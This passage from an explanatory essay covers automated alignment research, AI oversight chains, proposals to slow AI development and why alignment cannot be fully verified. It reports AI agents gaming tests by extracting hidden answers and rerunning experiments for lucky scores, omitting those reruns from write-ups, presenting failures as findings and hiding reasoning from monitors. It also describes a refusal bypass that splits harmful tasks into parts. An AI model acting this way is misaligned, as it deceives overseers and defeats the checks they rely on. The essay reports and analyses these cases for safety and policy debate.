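The method worked less well on tasks that the agents had not worked on, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and made the coding results worse. The researchers also used Anthropic's real training systems to try one of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, on Claude Sonnet 4. The model improved by half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not apply the method well, so better attempts may succeed. But a developer would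 need gains on real models to keep up with AI progress, and this experiment has not clearly produced any so far.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others discovered hidden answers by changing one response at a time and checking whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game, but had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is replacing having ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research.

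A follow-up by Chen and colleagues, published in August, dealt with more practical problems, covering ten kinds of failure that included sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents had up to 48 hours to retrain a small model to do better on several public tests. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. People submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

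Most of the methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In the trial closest to real oversight, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's data raised that version's score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72%. This is encouraging, although the audit was also scored by AI.

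The retraining probably also made the small models worse at following instructions, and the project's safeguard missed it. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The small models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, so each method passed. Ten falls out of ten were probably not due to chance, but checking one method at a time could not show that.

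### Does safety research speed up as much as capability research?

The same AI systems also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If safety research gains less than this from each new model, it falls further behind capabilities research even as it gets faster.

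Alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong points out that developers can ultimately measure capability by something like revenue, whereas they must rely on human judgement to assess alignment, and that judgement may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training, whereas some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them.

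### AI as a judge of research

Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that current models are not good at judging research. In the November round, which no model passed, Hong found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a particular problem for automated oversight, because an overseer with the same bias would tend to approve work by models like itself and would be least useful when a person had found something better.

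*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The better result achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, which was also the most common form of cheating in Chen and colleagues' project. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing,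 and the other omitted them. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which took up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

### Who checks the overseer?

Carlsmith distinguishes between examining work itself and examining how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook can still find out who wrote and reviewed it. With AI, people can study how a model behaves on tasks they can check, and use this to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. A scheming model, one that pursues a hidden goal, could spoil this evidence by behaving well whenever it might be caught.

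Carlsmith also divides research into three kinds. In the first, success means improving a number. In the second, ordinary science, experiments or mathematics can show that an idea is wrong. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or forecasting, people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and they often disagree. Anthropic's experiments were almost entirely of the first kind. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary science, and that AI could do huge amounts of it. People could then use the results to build better checks on conceptual research. He believes this has "a real shot" at working, if people also make enough time for it.

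Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their argument applies even if no model is scheming. Since researchers can't safely give a very powerful AI a chance to do serious harm, they have to test weaker models or use artificial situations, then judge how far the results apply to the real situation. No experiment settles that judgement, and people may be consistently wrong about it. They disagree with Carlsmith largely about how often ordinary alignment research depends on such judgements.

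Training may also make the remaining errors harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

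Similar models are likely to have similar blind spots. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on one mistaken theory of how models behave, they may be little better than one paper. Adding more agents doesn't solve this when they share their training. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a group of overseers may be less trustworthy than its members.

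### A chain of overseers

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and any fault passed on stays in every later generation. If failures are independent, the chance that the standards survive ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers replaced their models every four months, ten generations would take a little over three years.

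Now suppose someone outside the chain checks each generation and catches a fraction c of the failures, and people fix those failures before relying on that generation. The chance of getting through one generation safely rises to 0.95 + 0.05c.

| Share of failures that the outside check catches | Chance that sound standards survive ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
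| 95% | 98% |

Even a mediocre check helps a lot, provided it doesn't get worse. If it catches 90% of failures in the first generation, 80% in the second, and so on down to none in the tenth, the chance of success is 76%. The check also has to be independent of the overseers. If it normally catches 80% of failures, but half of all failures come from a blind spot they share, it catches only 40%, and the chance of success falls to 74%.

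Shared faults do not always make failure more likely. If one common flaw decided the outcome for every generation, all ten would succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would be 95% instead of 60%. But checks that shared the flaw would fail too, and nobody would notice. A developer that uses one family of models for both the chain and the checks therefore relies heavily on that family being sound.

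The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's two experiments illustrate the value of keeping a check separate. In the April experiment, the agents could send answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and they used this to extract the hidden answers. In the August experiment, a separate evaluator held the final test data, the operating system blocked the agents from reaching it, and the agents never saw the questions. Models from another company might also provide some independence, but this is limited because companies train their models on much of the same text. People can provide more independence, but they are slow.

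### Helping people decide

In the earlier example of a slow correction, deciding took 20 of the 24 months, so AI that helps people agree could save more time than any monitor. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. Group members write down their opinions on a political question. One AI model drafts statements the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group criticises the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

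*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the study in the spring of 2023. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more.

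Later work has been less encouraging about whether people will use such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which telling people that AI would run a discussion made them less willing to join it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out that although AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, participants must still spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a great deal of time, but somebody would have to check that each representative was faithful to the person it stood for, which is itself an alignment problem.

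Some critics object to AI mediation even if it works as intended. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason their way to their own conclusions. Volpe also argues that Habermas did not regard consensus as the goal of discussion. The Habermas Machine also risks sycophancy, because it looks for statements that it predicts people will approve of.

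The deeper objection is that accuracy doesn't give an AI the authority to decide for the people affected how much risk their town should accept from a new technology, or whose losses count for more. Even if an AI predicted perfectly what they would agree to, they would not have agreed to it, and they could not vote it out of office if they changed their minds. Systems can still act automatically on rules that people set. When OpenAI's systems stop a training job because a model has reached the internet, they carry out a decision that people made beforehand and can revise. People can hand over many urgent decisions this way, but writing and changing the rules will still take as long as people need to argue about them.

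## Can AI development be slowed to a pace institutions can follow?

People can settle some decisions in advance and hand some of the checking to AI, but they can't argue about hard questions much faster than they do now. The other way to help correction keep up with AI is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards and institutions can follow. For years, calls for pacing came mostly from critics of the AI companies, but in 2026 they also came from the people who run them.

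### Release, training and research

"Slowing AI" can mean at least five different things, and each leaves something else free to continue.

| What people slow | What can still continue |
|---|---|
| Public release | Training, and all use inside the company |
| Internal deployment | Training of new models, with help from older ones |
| Training runs | Research on better methods, and the purchase of chips |
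| Growth in computing power | Research that gets more out of existing chips |
| Automated AI research | Research by people |

Delaying a release is the simplest option, as the White House showed with GPT-5.6, but it protects people only from harm that starts with public use. OpenAI had not released the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, for example. Delaying releases also doesn't lengthen the time capabilities take to double. If a company holds each model back for six months while capabilities double every four months, its staff will be using a model about 2.8 times as capable as the best one outsiders can examine.

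Staff at the leading companies are already arguing about whether to slow development. More than two dozen anonymous sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models internal and sell only products built on them, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't judge how alarming the tests were.

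Keeping models internal is a bad tradeoff if alignment is an ongoing process. It spares the public some harm, but it also removes the users, journalists and outside researchers who might notice a failure. Users made GPT-4o's flattery obvious, for example. The company can also still use the model to build its successor, which is the use most likely to shorten the doubling time.

The staff who remain may also have worse tools for monitoring models. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the milder claim in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring a model's written reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down.

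Limits on training runs take effect before a dangerous model exists, but progress can accumulate while they are in place. Suppose a company stops training for a year while chips and methods improve as before. In the extreme case, its first model after the pause makes up the whole year at once, an eightfold jump if the doubling time is four months. The real jump would probably be smaller, because developers learn a lot from training large models. But correction works worst when a jump is sudden, so a pause in training works better if people also slow research or the growth of computing power.

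### How slow is slow enough?

The earlier formula for growth during a correction cycle also gives the speed limit that a cycle needs. To keep growth during a cycle of L months at or below a factor of k, the doubling time T must be at least:

T = L / log₂(k)

| Length of cycle | Shortest doubling time for k = 2 | For k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month audit | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| One-year cycle | 12 months | 6 months |
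| Two-year law | 24 months | 12 months |

At today's doubling time of about four months, capability grows eightfold in a year. Limiting growth to fourfold within a one-year cycle would mean slowing progress by a third, to a doubling time of six months. That is close to METR's estimate of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, so developers would only have to undo the recent acceleration. Limiting growth to twofold would mean slowing progress by two-thirds, to a doubling time of twelve months, which is much slower than any trend METR has reported.

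Freezing one input may not be enough. In Cotra's simplest case, computing power and better software contribute equally to progress. If the computing power used for training stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. That would meet the six-month limit, but meeting the twelve-month limit would also require software progress to slow by a third.

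Developers could also reach the same average by pausing. To limit growth to a factor of two a year, they could work at full speed for four months and then stop for eight. By comparison, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted less than a month in total, and each covered only part of its work.

A fixed speed limit requires someone to estimate the length of the cycle beforehand. A gate avoids this by letting developers advance by an agreed amount and then making them wait until people have finished checking and correcting. If that takes three months, a developer whose capabilities double every four months loses no time. If it takes two years, the developer waits 20 months after the first doubling. Most serious proposals are gates of some kind. They give companies a strong reason to want faster institutions, though a company could also shorten its wait by pressing for shallower checks.

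### From a request for tools to a ban

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July 2026 is the most cautious proposal, since it would not slow anything yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

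OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and other senior researchers. Their support is weaker evidence of what ordinary staff think. A count that Mowshowitz relays found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, gave the process view as a reason, saying that people must keep investing in alignment and can't solve it once and for all.

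Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too soft. He objected to the signatories' opening claim that a much better future is possible but not guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares some of this criticism but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people who disagree about the danger sign. It also means the signatories have not agreed on when anyone should use the tools.

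*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a more definite scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause similar work too. They would then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they had met set safety thresholds. Because several companies would share this trigger commitment, the one that found a problem would not fall behind for having tested its model.

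*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September. The timing drew some suspicion because a pause in training could have freed some chips for customers. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

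Amodei published a three-step plan the same month. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. He worries about faster progress combined with the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones in that attack could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

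Pachocki puts more weight on compulsion. He wants governments to turn the companies' own safety frameworks into mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he doubts that any developer can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training runs. It sets out the view that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that making these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

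The most restrictive proposals would prohibit superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter with more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. They want a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. A gate requires a developer to show that its next step is safe enough, but this ban would require scientists to agree about superintelligence itself, and nobody knows how long that would take. MIRI similarly demands a halt until researchers have solved alignment.

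Governments have so far agreed to much less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

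Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be quick for diplomacy, but it is long enough for three doublings, and countries would then have to put the framework into effect.

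### How would anyone check?

A slowdown that nobody can verify gives each participant a reason to cheat and to suspect the others. The most promising thing to check is computing power, because it is physical. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. A few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, and data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

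Inspectors could therefore count chips and visit data centres, much as they visit nuclear plants. Engineers could also build chips that report their location or measure how much they are used. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments may want to build the capability for a coordinated halt before they need it, and outlines the technical measures this would take. If a country later expelled its inspectors, the others would need another way to enforce the agreement. Carlsmith suggests that they might have to rely on the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and that countries might even agree to build data centres in places vulnerable to attack.

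Research on better methods is much harder to detect because it needs fewer chips and less space, and a government could hide it. The Soviet Union was able to hide a huge biological weapons programme for years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, because the treaty had no effective means of verification.

Better methods also make any hidden chips more useful. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading developer pauses completely, and a rogue project with a fraction s of its computing power starts with the same methods and keeps improving them. If those improvements halve the computing power needed every h months, the project catches up with the paused leader after h × log₂(1/s) months.

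| Rogue project's share of computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Cutting the hidden computing power to a tenth therefore gains a little over two years at the central estimate. That estimate is from before AI did much of the research, so the computing power needed may now halve faster. A pause would tend to slow the halving, since fewer people would work on new methods, with fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that a pause could last for decades. A few years would be enough time to pass one or two laws of the kind that take two years.

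Restarting may be as difficult as stopping. A developer can show its secret methods to a domestic regulator that builds no AI itself, but rival countries have no such neutral party between them. If American developers had to show an international body why their next model was safe, the US government would assume that anything in the safety case might reach Beijing. The leader would give up part of its lead each time it asked for permission, and any secret projects would benefit.

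No rival governments have yet run any of this together. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which shows that outsiders can work inside a willing company, but not that inspectors could find a project its owners wanted to hide.

### What should the limit measure?

A gate also needs a measure of how far a developer has advanced. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, proposed one and gave OpenAI's own figures. Before a model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict text. If it gives probability p to the word or word fragment that comes next, its loss at that point is −ln(p). Developers average this over a large body of text to get the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing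 at random among four words.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it reflects chips, data and methods in one number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Companies would each adopt the same perplexity limits and promise not to pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

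Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so does not affect pretraining loss. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, but GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

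His other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan thinks doing so may carry a greater risk of misalignment, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

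凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These describe the danger better than loss does, but all three are harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that ability, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had passed a threshold for speeding up research. A limit based on these measures would be harder to get around than one based on loss, but less precise and easier to dispute.

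### Rivals and open-weight models

A company that slows down alone may just lose its lead to another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if everyone slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Closed developers' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is short by some measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. If the gap is three months,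 a closed developer that paused alone would have time for one three-month audit before an open-weight model caught up. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the quick fix OpenAI used on GPT-4o would no longer be available.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leaders may be further ahead than they look. Some followers also learn from the leaders' products and published methods, and would probably slow down if there were less to learn from. But neither point makes a long unilateral pause safe. A system of limits that left out open-weight developers would also soon fail.

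Carlsmith disputes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if the rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, it makes sense to rush too, since winning is safer and better for you. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

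Whether holding back is worthwhile depends on how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by its own country is worth 1, and a world led by the rival is worth r. If neither side rushes, suppose the result is worth the average of the two led worlds, (1 + r)/2. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better whenever r is more than about 0.11. In this example, a government would want to race against a country that had stopped only if it considered a rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction.

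Each side's best move is then to copy the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Trust matters a great deal here, and announcing that the other side will certainly cheat can lead it to cheat. The numbers are invented, though, and Carlsmith accepts that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush anyway. A coalition without China and the United States would be fragile from the start.

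### Antitrust law and concentrated power

Competitors who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel, which antitrust law exists to stop. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust among the difficulties of a slowdown. Amodei likewise writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Companies can reduce the problem by adopting limits individually, as Pachocki suggested. A law that imposes the same standard on every developer would avoid it altogether, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. But pacing would then depend, at least at first, on the slow legislatures it is meant to help.

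The objection that restraint could concentrate power is harder to answer. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a government or coalition might gather all frontier research into one project, or use its own AI to gain overwhelming military superiority. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, ranks this concentration of power among the main ways restraint could do more harm than good. Policing secret research worldwide would also require surveillance that is frightening in itself.

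These dangers vary with the proposal. The FAA can ground an aircraft without owning an airline, and a national regulator could stop a training run without controlling any AI. The danger grows at the international level, where no neutral body exists. Racing also concentrates power in whichever company or country wins, and companies concentrate power when they keep their best models internal. Sunset clauses and several independent supervisors could limit abuse, but they would be hard to design well in an emergency. This is the best argument for the preparation that the July signatories asked for.

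Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian governments, either because only democracies regulate or because a freeze gives authoritarian governments time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Because of this risk, Amodei proposes seeking agreement among democracies before agreement with everyone else, though this leaves the hardest rival to negotiate with until last.

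### The price of delay

Slowing AI development would delay any benefits from it and would be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so any government that slowed the industry would have to withstand pressure from angry investors.

If AI development were slowed, some people would die waiting for cures. Bostrom has argued that if safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, even a perfectly managed delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lasts at most a few years. In such models, the value of waiting longer depends more on how fast the danger falls than on how large it is. Roughly, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying from something else that year.

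Suppose there is a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year then removes 5 percentage points, the second 3.75, and each later year less. Whether to slow development for another year depends on what people compare these reductions with.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Delay stays worthwhile for |
|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for an individual's death | 3 years |
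| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for an individual's death | 7 years |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for some other existential catastrophe | 14 years |

The starting risk and the rate of research are made up for illustration, but the spread between the rows shows that people who care mainly about those now alive will accept a much shorter delay than people who care mainly about future generations, even if they agree about the danger. Carlsmith, who gives future generations a lot of weight, would favour a delay of at least a few years. The same reasoning counts against demanding near certainty before lifting a pause, because late in a delay each extra year removes very little risk.

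Slowing AI development also delays the defences that AI could provide. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, since people will need capable and aligned AI to secure computer systems and protect against other agents. He adds that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness. Developers could meet part of the need by using their existing models for defence while they slow the development of new ones.

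### What would people do with the time?

Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time, which is why Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense. The models then could not deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is convincing about research, but it is also a reason to be wary of a single long pause. If researchers learn mainly from current models, they may run out of useful experiments until somebody builds a slightly stronger model.

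Carlsmith prefers a regime that sets conditions for each new level of capability and does not assume that anyone will solve alignment once and for all. Developers would continue safety research, much of it with AI, and move up a level only when they had met the conditions. Alignment would remain an ongoing process, but development would slow when safety work fell behind. The main weakness is that the conditions may not be good enough. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that current methods could let a dangerous model through, however long people took to apply them.

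The signatories of the July statement want time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but Soares doubts that either would be of any use once AI systems are seriously improving themselves. He and Yudkowsky would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, so that the enhanced people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Carlsmith thinks people can count on a slowdown of a few years at most, which might be enough for the research he and Amodei have in mind but would be much too short for the enhancement Soares wants.

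## Would solving alignment before a takeoff avoid the problem?

A slowdown of a few years would give researchers more time. On the property view, they should use it to solve alignment before anyone builds a system too powerful to correct, and nobody should build one until they succeed. If that worked, it would matter much less how quickly laws, audits and public debate move.

### The case for solving it first

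If people get only one chance with a superintelligence, as MIRI argues, better monitoring and faster regulators would come too late, so the system has to have the right goals from the start. MIRI divides this task into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would still be good if a very capable system pursued it to the limit, and inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers can reward behaviour but have no method for giving a model a particular goal or confirming that the model has it.

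MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured only genetic success, yet people came to crave sugar and fat, which were good signs of nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise give an AI goals that fit its developers' wishes at first but diverge from them once the AI has more options. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than evolution, so the analogy shows that goals could diverge in this way but not by how much.

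MIRI wants a halt that lasts "for as long as necessary". Governments would prepare an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on who can order a shutdown. The advantage over continued correction is that institutions would only have to enforce the halt until researchers had solved alignment, rather than keep pace with AI indefinitely.

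### Großmann's reply

Großmann argued in November 2026 that researchers cannot finish solving alignment, for three reasons: alignment has no fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet a target, and individually aligned systems may still do harm together.

The goal of alignment changes because people disagree about values and change their minds. Many people now reject views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago. AI may cause some of this change, for instance if people who use it every day come to accept that it should act more independently. Facts change too. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding.

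This objection is stronger against outer alignment than against inner alignment. MIRI defines the technical problem as robustly directing a superintelligence at intended objectives, and a method for that could exist even if people never agreed on the objectives. Großmann also discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, and finds it more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. But people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

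The claim about groups has some experimental support. Großmann cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which pressure to conform could drive a whole population of AI agents to the opposite of their default opinion. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites a finding that models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but only about 6–17% when researchers split it into innocent-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session.

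Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of groups established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. MIRI could also accept that solving alignment is not sufficient, since it would still be necessary if a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. This is a good reason to keep regulators and monitors after researchers find a solution, but it does not show that people can do without a solution.

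### What the verification results rule out

The claim about guarantees relies on computer science results about how hard it is to verify a system. Verifying a system means proving that it has some property, such as never taking a forbidden action, in every situation it could meet. Großmann collects these results, including one from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025).

| What people want to verify | Difficulty in the worst case |
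|---|---|
| A simple property of a common type of neural network | NP-complete |
| That a sufficiently flexible AI system meets a strict safety requirement | coNP-complete |
| That a system with finitely many states obeys a rule about the order of events | PSPACE-complete |
| A simple property of one idealised type of transformer, the design behind chatbots | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any non-trivial property of the behaviour of any program | Undecidable |

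"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method becomes impractically slow on some large cases. In the coNP case, one bad example proves that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe requires ruling out every possible bad example. The next two classes are at least as hard, and no method can give the right answer in every case of an undecidable problem.

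*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a perfect verifier is impossible. If one existed, somebody could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verifier declares it aligned and behaves well otherwise. The verifier would be wrong about this AI, so it would not be perfect.

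Franco and Gershenson find the same problem in AI agents that can run programs. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, only if it finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires knowing whether the harmless program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

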